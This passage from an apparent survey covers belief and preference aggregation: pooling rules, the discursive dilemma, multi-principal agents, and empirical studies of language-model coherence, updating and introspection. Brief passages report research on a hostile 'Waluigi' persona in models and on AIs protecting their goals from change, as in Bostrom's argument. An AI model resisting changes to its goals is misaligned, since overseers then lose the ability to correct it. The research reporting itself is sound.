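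Geometric pooling lowers the probability of both alternatives and raises that of the default. Each sub-agent's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20, using natural logarithms. Under linear pooling it falls to −0.56, because each sub-agent now faces a real chance of an outcome it had almost ruled out. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some sub-agents better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. They also prove that some groups of sub-agents can't all gain from geometric pooling, whatever their weights.

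### How much depends on the logarithm

These results depend little on the choice of a logarithmic utility. With two outcomes, the argument assumes only that each sub-agent prefers the outcome it considers likelier, so any utility that increases with probability gives the same result. The theorem about linear pooling also holds for any such utility. For every outcome, averaging takes probability away from the sub-agents that value it more and gives it to those that value it less, so the weighted sum of their gains is negative. In the three-outcome example, both sub-agents still gain from geometric pooling if their utility is the probability itself rather than its logarithm.

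The results depend much more on the link between what a sub-agent expects and what it wants. Lee and colleagues give an example without that link. One sub-agent is nearly certain of the first of two outcomes but wants the second, and the other is nearly certain of the second but wants the first. The pool gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so both sub-agents gain, even with only two outcomes. Linear pooling also gives 1/2, so the impossibility result for linear pooling no longer holds either.

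The theorems also depend on the distributions being goals. Forecasters normally measure accuracy with the logarithm, and by that measure every agent expects its own credences to score higher than any others. In the three-outcome example, sub-agent 1 expects its own credences to score −0.33 and the pool's to score −0.48. If "gain" meant an increase in the accuracy a sub-agent expects, no sub-agent could gain by adopting different credences, under any pooling rule. The theorems therefore don't give ordinary forecasters a reason to pool their beliefs.

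The choice of the logarithmic score is also tied to the choice of geometric pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* considers a forecaster who hires several experts and is paid according to a scoring rule. To maximize worst-case profit, the forecaster should use the pooling rule that matches the scoring rule. Geometric pooling matches the logarithmic score, and linear pooling matches the squared-distance score that Joyce used to defend coherence.

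### Whether real networks contain such parts

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", named after a Nintendo villain. Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile persona. Suppose training increases the weight of a benevolent sub-agent, "Luigi", while keeping the network's overall output almost unchanged. In Lee and colleagues' model, the weight of an opposed sub-agent must then rise, or the weight of another friendly one must fall, to cancel the change. They also prove, approximately for small changes, that deliberately bringing out the hostile sub-agent and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Neither result establishes that a hostile persona in an actual language model is a component with a weight that training can adjust.

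They also prove that any distribution without zeros is the geometric pool of any number of different sub-agents. One can choose all but one of them freely and then calculate the last. With equal weights, a probability of 0.75 could be the pool of 0.9 and 0.5, of 0.99 and 0.083, or of countless other pairs. So the fact that a network's output can be split this way is no evidence that the network has parts.

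Requiring every sub-agent to gain would exclude many of these splits, but Lee and colleagues give no strong reason to think networks satisfy the requirement. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the text that occurs, whether or not its hypothetical sub-agents gain from being combined. Whether a network satisfies the requirement also depends on how finely one divides it, because a sub-agent that gains may itself consist of smaller ones that lose.

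Lee and colleagues offer their theory as a mathematical baseline and acknowledge that its sub-agents need not correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained model. To show that a real network works this way, researchers would have to identify components inside it, measure each one's probabilities separately, and check that strengthening or removing a component changes the output as geometric pooling predicts.

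## Combining judgments and preferences into one agent

A team that has pooled its members' probabilities may still need yes-or-no answers. If the members vote on connected questions, the majority's answers can contradict each other even though every member is consistent, and in 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule resembling majority voting avoids this. Members may also want different things. If they share a prior, one agent can serve them all efficiently by maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If their priors differ, an efficient agent must shift weight towards whoever predicts best, and members who predict worse may not accept this.

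### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

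Each judge follows the law, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability while a majority also denies liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took this case from legal scholars and called the general problem the discursive dilemma. The court could vote only on the two conditions and derive the verdict from them, which makes the defendant liable, or it could vote only on the verdict, in which case the defendant is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures.

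The two procedures can disagree even when the members are unanimous about the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees own a company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all of them oppose the purchase. But each claim has two supporters, so under the premise-based procedure the company buys the guard.

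Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. If "yes" counts as a credence of 1 and "no" as 0, the judges' average credences are 2/3 in a valid contract, 2/3 in a breach and 1/3 in both. These averages are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the court rounds each one to a yes or a no.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a cleverer voting rule could solve the problem. They assumed that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every claim on the agenda or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts any claim on the agenda that follows from the others). They proved that no rule can guarantee the same for the group's judgments while meeting three conditions:

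- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more, as long as the agenda includes two separate claims, their conjunction and its negation.

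The example of the three judges shows how the proof works. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the court must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three would be a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach. But then it must also accept that there was a contract, which it has rejected.

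For a larger odd number of members, one can add pairs in which one member accepts both claims and the other rejects both. Each pair gives each of the three statements one more supporter. With an even number, the members can split equally between "both" and "not both", so the group has to accept these two statements together or accept neither.

The theorem also covers two-thirds majorities, unanimity and even minority rule. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, says the full theory of the subject began with this step, because List and Pettit had moved from studying one troublesome way of voting to studying which conditions on a rule are compatible.

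### Ways out

List and Pettit consider systematicity the most demanding of their conditions, and the premise-based procedure gives it up by treating the verdict differently from the other questions. This requires the members to agree on which questions are the premises. The procedure can also reward lying. Judge 1 believes the defendant isn't liable, but the procedure will produce the opposite verdict if Judge 1 votes honestly. If Judge 1 falsely denies that the contract was valid, a majority will reject that premise and the court will find the defendant not liable.

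A group can also take its questions in sequence and vote only on those that its earlier answers leave open. If the court votes first on the contract and the breach, it accepts both and has to find the defendant liable. If it votes first on the contract and liability, it finds that there was a contract but no liability, and so must conclude that there was no breach. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the verdict. Groups often decide questions in sequence without planning to. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and by September is no longer free to decide about other spending. A team of AI agents that keeps a long record of its decisions would be in the same position.

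The other solutions have different drawbacks. If an odd number of members can be arranged in a single line so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other, majority voting gives the group the middle member's judgments. Discussion may bring members closer to such an arrangement but can't guarantee it. Giving one member the final say also works, but it sacrifices anonymity.

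A group that can leave questions open could stay consistent by requiring a very large majority. With $k$ questions, it is enough for more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members to support each claim the group accepts. For three questions the threshold is two-thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject any one accepted claim. At least one member must then accept all the claims, and if each member is consistent, the claims are too. But the three judges would need to be unanimous to pass this threshold, and they disagree on every question, so they would leave every question open.

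A Bayesian designer can avoid the theorem by never rounding the team's probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts. The team keeps its pooled probabilities and chooses the action with the greatest expected utility. This brings back the difficulties of pooling, and it does not help a court or a safety board that has to publish its findings.

### Groups as agents

List and Pettit went on to argue that an organized group can be an agent in its own right. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as anything that has states representing how things are and states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. List argues that firms and nation-states meet this definition because social scientists can't explain what they do without attributing beliefs and goals to them. If an explanation requires a property, we have a provisional reason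 to think the property is real. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because treating them as one agent wouldn't improve any explanation.

The impossibility theorem supports this view by showing that a rational group's judgments can't simply match its members' judgments question by question. The employee-owned company can decide to buy a guard that no employee wants to buy. A designer therefore needs to do more than test each member of a team. Three AI agents might each advise against a dangerous action while their procedure for combining judgments leads the team to take it.

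List's argument that group agents are real is less convincing than this practical point. Anyone who knows the employees' votes and the company's voting rule can predict its decision without attributing beliefs to the company. We may need such beliefs to explain Microsoft, whose internal workings are too complicated to follow, but that could reflect the observer's limits.

List describes group agents as AI systems with social instead of electronic hardware. Groups and machines also raise similar questions of responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks autonomous machines will create similar gaps in responsibility, and that both companies and machines might bear responsibility themselves. He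 would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to be a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous and that there are other ways to check an AI's quality.

List also acknowledges that a group's attitudes depend entirely on those of its members, while an AI system's designers only cause it to have its attitudes. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to a team of AI systems but does not directly bear on whether a single system is an agent.

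### A language model as a vote among authors

A language model learns from the writing of many people, so its training might work like a vote. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) proposed this as one explanation for the contradictions in the models of that time. One model they tried put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

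Authors can produce a circle like this even when each of them is consistent. Suppose three authors rank players A, B and C from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then believe that A is taller than B, two that B is taller than C, and two that C is taller than A.

Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short texts in an artificial language with only two relations, which can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each society produced 101,000 texts, on which Betz and Richardson trained a separate language model from scratch. To measure a model's credence in a sentence, they hid the relation and recorded the probability the model gave to each way of filling the gap.

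When most authors had a view and could express it, the models' credences were close to the share of authors who agreed, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.024. When few did, the difference was as high as 0.2. Some models violated up to one in five of the constraints that rule out circles. The models' violation rates correlated at 0.54 with those in the authors' combined votes.

Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own output for 600 steps. At each step, the model started from sentences in which it had high credence, wrote texts continuing from them, and trained on the texts it rated most probable. These texts often followed the logic of the language, so they sometimes included consequences to which the model had given low credence. Training on them raised that credence. For societies of 15 authors who disagreed widely and stated only some of their beliefs, the average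 violation rate fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement.

The evidence that voting caused the contradictions is weaker than the evidence that self-training reduced them. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than 30% of the variation between models. The test for violations is also stricter than coherence. Someone who gives each of the three rankings above a probability of 1/3 has credence 2/3 in each link of the circle. Those credences are coherent, but the test counts them as a violation because any two of them add up to more than 1. Some of what Betz and Richardson measured may therefore be ordinary uncertainty, which becomes a contradiction only if the model has to answer yes or no. They left open whether voting also explains why models trained on natural language contradict themselves, and called for experiments.

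### One agent for several principals

A team that agrees on all the facts may still disagree about what to do. Suppose an agent acts for several people, its principals. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call the foundational result on group decisions that are both rational and democratic. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for two principals with a common prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the expected value of

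$$w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the principals' utilities and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ never change.

The weights can be found on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with one principal's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The agent can also choose between two policies at random, which gives it every point on the line between them, so the points form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. This is true whatever the principals believe. If they share a prior, their two expectations can also be merged into one, so the agent can keep the same weights after making an observation.

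Critch and Russell give an example of a problem that arises without a common prior. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

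A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because once it sees the cake, its choice depends only on the weights, which sum to 1. It splits the cake if both weights are between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the principal with the greater weight. If the weights are exactly 1/3 and 2/3, the robot could break the tie by colour, but one principal would still expect at most 20.

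### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the form that a Pareto-optimal policy must take when principals have different beliefs, and Critch and Russell developed the result. The agent judges each action's value to a principal by that principal's own beliefs. After the observations $o_1, \dots, o_i$, it gives principal $j$ a weight proportional to

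$$w_j\,P_j(o_1, \dots, o_i \mid \text{the agent's actions so far})$$

The second factor is the probability that principal $j$ assigned to what the agent has seen. The weights therefore update as in Bayes' theorem, with principals in place of hypotheses. The agent acts as if it were unsure whether it lived in a world that fits Alice's beliefs, where only her utility matters, or one that fits Bob's, where only his does. If the principals have the same beliefs, the second factor is the same for both, and their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

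If the starting weights in the cake example are equal, a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have split the cake. Both would want this because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

Over a long period, small differences in belief can give one person far more weight than another. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice gives a recurring event a probability of 0.6, and Bob gives it 0.5. If the event happens 300 times out of 500, Alice's weight becomes about 24,000 times Bob's, although his forecasts were only slightly worse.

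### Whether principals would accept this

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moved around a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that each move would fail with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, the first principal's relative weight had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to 0 and could never recover.

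Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step, by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs. The second principal's expected reward fell sharply when the agent changed direction, and the first principal's fell as soon as a move failed. They worry that a principal whose expected reward has fallen might be tempted to stop cooperating. If the other principal foresees this, it can prevent them from agreeing in the first place. For example, if Alice expects Bob to seize half of a red cake, but would herself let him keep all of a green one, the bet is worth only 0.9 × 20 = 18 to her, and she would rather split the cake whatever its colour.

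Principals can also gain by lying about their beliefs. Suppose Bob announces that he is only 50% sure of green, while Alice reports honestly. If the cake is red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5 and the robot splits it. If it is green, they are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5 and Bob gets it all. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, instead of the 27 he would expect if he reported honestly. Alice expects 18, less than the 20 she would get from an even split. Critch and Russell rule this out by assuming that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge when they create the agent. By Aumann's theorem, the principals can then disagree only if their priors differ.

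Some people would object to the bet even if everyone were honest and kept to it. If the probability of a red cake is $p$, the bet is worth $30p$ to Alice and $30(1-p)$ to Bob, or 30 in total, while splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. No single credence makes the bet better than splitting for both of them. They both want the bet only because they disagree about the facts, and economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A designer with an opinion about the colour might therefore prefer to split the cake, but then Alice and Bob might refuse to share a robot.

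Critch and Russell most want to prevent a race in which two nations that can't agree on a joint AI system each build their own, with less time for safety. Shifting weights could make joint ownership more attractive when the nations sign. But a nation that has lost its influence over a powerful system has far more reason to break the agreement than Bob has over a cake, so the design needs a means of enforcement that the theorem doesn't provide. Guaranteeing each nation a minimum weight would reduce the expected gains, but might make the agreement more likely to last.

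### One agent as a coalition

Richard Ngo uses coalitions to describe single agents as well. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers the prediction that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic until they pursue one simple thing that people would consider worthless. This might not happen, partly because AIs may try to prevent it. Nick Bostrom argued that agents have reason to protect their goals from change, even when those goals differ greatly from one agent to another, so an AI with many goals might keep them. Ngo models such an AI as a coalition of sub-agents, each with its own goals.

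Ngo doubts that a weighted sum of utilities describes such a coalition well. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum gives all the cakes to whoever has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and the smallest bribe could decide who gets them. The agent also has to ask its members for their utilities, and they could lie. Ngo therefore identifies coalitional agents with decision procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that no member gains by lying.

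Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, likes the idea of agency as a coalition but rejects this definition because one can make any procedure incentive-compatible by building the members' lies into it, a result economists call the revelation principle. The cake robot, for example, could ask Bob for his real credence and then use 50% on his behalf whenever that helps him. Bob would have no reason to lie, and Alice would be no better off.

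Sudhir also thinks Ngo confuses an outcome with the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a cake is worth 3 dollars to Alice and 4 to Bob, and an auction gives it to the higher bidder at the price of the lower bid. If both bid honestly, Bob gets the cake for 3 dollars. If Alice bids 5, she pays 4 dollars for something worth 3 to her, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The cake goes to the person who values it most, as it would if the combined agent maximized the sum of their utilities, but the auctioneer doesn't have to trust what anyone says. Sudhir would define a coalition by how close it comes to Pareto-optimal outcomes, and would count internal friction as making it less of an agent. This seems the better definition, although Sudhir concedes that it covers only members who maximize expected utility themselves.

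*Hierarchical Agency* also requires such theories to represent a group and its members as the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo later helped develop a model that does meet it. The model treats a neural network as a geometric pool of sub-agents, where the pool and the sub-agents are all probability distributions.

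A coalition can also have preferences that no maximizer of expected utility has. If Alice and Bob both want an indivisible cake, their coalition may prefer tossing a coin for it to giving it to either of them outright. An expected utility maximizer that cares only about who gets the cake values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, which can't be more than both. But once the coin lands in Alice's favour, Bob has a reason to demand another toss, and the coalition's original preference gives it no reason to refuse. The coalition has to stick to a plan it made before it knew the result, as an updateless agent would.

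## How far language models and teams of them fit the theory

Most AI agents now in use run on language models. Companies train these models on text and practice tasks rather than deriving them from theorems about coherence or trust, so only measurement can show how Bayesian they are. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the best models stated nearly coherent probabilities, and large models revised theirs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Coherence got worse when a problem was vague, and updating got worse in long interactions. Models could sometimes predict their own behaviour better than an outsider could. In most tests, teams of identical models gained at least as much from voting as from debate. Groups often failed to use facts that only one member knew.

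In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson hypothesized that suitably designed and trained language models can show advanced rational skills. They thought the pre-trained models of the time contradicted themselves too often to count as having beliefs. But no single model's failure could refute the hypothesis, because it claims only that some model could succeed. Asking how far particular models depart from the theory, and on what kinds of question, is more informative.

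### Which number is the credence?

A tester can ask a language model to state a probability, or read the probability it gives to "yes" as its next piece of text. Both methods measure output. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's "beliefs" in terms of output, as the probability estimates it gives when prompted. This definition is enough for someone who will act on those estimates, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do when nobody asks it for a probability.

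Taking a model's probability from its first word can give a very different result from asking it to state a number. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, violated this rule by 0.293 with the first method and by 0.122 with the second. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, violated it by only 0.064. However, its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which was correct, added up to about 1.14, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against it if it bet at those probabilities.

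Researchers can also try to estimate belief from a model's internal activity. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a probe called sAwMIL, which estimates how far a model treats a claim as true, false or neither. The paper's coherence test consists of four inequalities, and no combination of model and subject passed all four for more than 0.206% of the pairs of statements. This result overstates the models' incoherence, because the test counts violations of any size, and errors by the probe, as failures.

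### Coherence across related questions

In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events and combined its answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the sums deviated from zero systematically, much as people's do.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven newer models a harder test, in which they had to infer something the question didn't state. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. Three sources have reported on it, and each source is either careful or careless. From the track records, the probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be

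$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked each model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared its direct answer about the plant with the answer its other probabilities implied. A model can pass this test even if all its answers are wrong, as long as they are consistent with each other.

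The table gives the gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across rewordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
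| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. It is statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of coherence on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap as each other, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording of the question, so asking several times and averaging would reduce the gap. Gemini's answers also varied, but around inconsistent values, so asking again would not remove the inconsistency. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions and consistently off on a few.

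All seven models did well on simple items that gave every probability, with an average gap of at most 0.055. The gaps were largest when the item described probabilities in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. On those items the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT. This is a concern for designers because real problems seldom come with their probabilities written out.

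Incoherence was also a useful warning of error. Within each model, answers with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with a gap of at most 0.1. This is partly automatic, since two different estimates can't both be right, but the check works without an answer key. It doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two estimates differed widely, the implied one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

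### Updating on evidence

Researchers can test conditionalization by prompting a model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, calculating the posterior (the credence it should have after the evidence), and comparing this with the posterior it gives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o and a Claude model, replicating an experiment on people. Both models gave posteriors close to the calculated ones, although the deviations were statistically significant.

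In another scenario from the same work, GPT-4o treated the evidence as impossible under one of the hypotheses in 99% of its answers. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis a posterior of 100%, but about a quarter of GPT-4o's posteriors were below 95%.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. It measured how closely the changes in a model's credences correlated with the changes Bayes' theorem required, and found that larger and more capable models did better. But correlation ignores scale, so a model that always changed its log-odds by half the right amount would get a perfect score. In the warehouse robot's position, that model would raise its credence in a faulty sensor from 0.1 to only 0.31, when the evidence supports 0.64.

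*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same measure to both the probabilities models state and estimates of their internal beliefs, making it one of the few studies to examine more than output. The models could update in an approximately Bayesian way, but this deteriorated over long interactions. This weakness would especially affect an agent that works on one task for days.

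Models can also deviate from Bayes' rule when told to follow it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict over three rounds of argument from a prosecutor or a defender. The large models' posteriors correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, and some deviations remained even when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule. Large models could also imitate several non-Bayesian rules when given the equations. Following a supplied formula shows that a model can calculate, but reveals little about how it revises its views without one.

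*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation. This is compatible with the more favorable results, since a model can approximate the right answer and still fail a strict test. The paper also suggests that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates in scientific research. A program would then do the conditionalizing, and the model would propose hypotheses and assess how well each explains the evidence.

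Language models can be trained to update better. In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a Bayesian program that recommended flights to a customer whose preferences it had to infer. The models became much better at updating, including on tasks they had not been trained on. Training on the program's guesses, some of which were wrong, worked better than training on the correct answers, presumably because the guesses showed how confident one should be after seeing only a little evidence.

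### Predicting their own answers

Ideal agents such as logical inductors come to know their own credences within a shrinking margin of error. The usual test of a language model's self-knowledge is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about that behaviour. Without that comparison, a correct prediction might come from general knowledge of how language models behave.

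In one experiment, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model further (fine-tuned it) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recounts that it did better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Another experiment trained models to choose between options by applying random weights to their attributes. When asked in a separate conversation, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those driving their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights from common sense (0.10 and −0.01). But the trained models might have retrieved a fact about their preferences that the training had stored, without monitoring their decisions.

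Models do less well without such training. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs somewhat well in an earlier study. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, all the models in that study were barely better than chance at predicting which rule they would use.

Other experiments found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), self-reflection did not improve accuracy. The models relied on cues anyone could use, such as a request for a "factual" sentence. *Agentic Large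 Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. Together, the experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of their own habits but little ability to observe a particular calculation as it happens.

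Predicting whether an answer is correct is a different task from predicting the answer. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were correct, though less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. An agent needs this ability to decide when to calculate further or ask for help.

### Whether coherence rises with capability

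The correlation between size and Bayesian updating suggests that larger models are more coherent. So does Potash's test, in which Anthropic's small model, Haiku, had three times the average gap of its larger one, Opus. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence, though. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when Potash compared three wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

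A paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme appeared to point the other way in early 2026. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They collected many answers to each question and divided a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

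Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance was first called "incoherence" and later "error-incoherence".

This share rose with the length of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half was more erratic than the shorter half, though about as accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share on easy questions and a larger one on the hardest, though the result for the hardest questions was very noisy. The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

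A writer called RobertM disputed this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of error due to variance, has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.06. The larger model has less of both, and its total error is a fifth as large, but its "incoherence" is 75% rather than 25%. RobertM thought a superintelligent system that almost never failed could therefore count as extremely incoherent and still be dangerous.

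One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. The authors accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications, and they revised the accompanying blog post. But he defended the results, pointing out that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings and that the effect of task length was extremely robust. He also argued that low bias is reassuring, because any unintended goal would then vary from one run to the next.

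The critics have the better case on size. One of the two settings in the reply is a survey that asked people to rank animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and the other uses small networks trained to imitate a simple optimization program. The setting with real language models gave the mixed result. The Hot Mess paper has the better case on length, although *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results it examines. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that erratic errors have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

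None of this bears directly on coherence in the Bayesian sense. A model that always gives A a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.6 has no variance, yet a bookmaker can always offer it bets that guarantee it a loss. A perfectly coherent agent can also have high variance if it picks at random between two options it values equally. The dispute therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the evidence that larger models are more coherent, which is modest and comes from a few model families.

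### Voting and debate

Dividing error into bias and variance is more useful for teams. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. Copies of one model therefore count as independent members only for random errors, because they share every systematic error.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared two ways of using five copies of a small model. In one, the copies answered separately and the most common answer won. In the other, they read each other's answers and answered again for several rounds before voting. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, for debates in which every copy saw all the answers.

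| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

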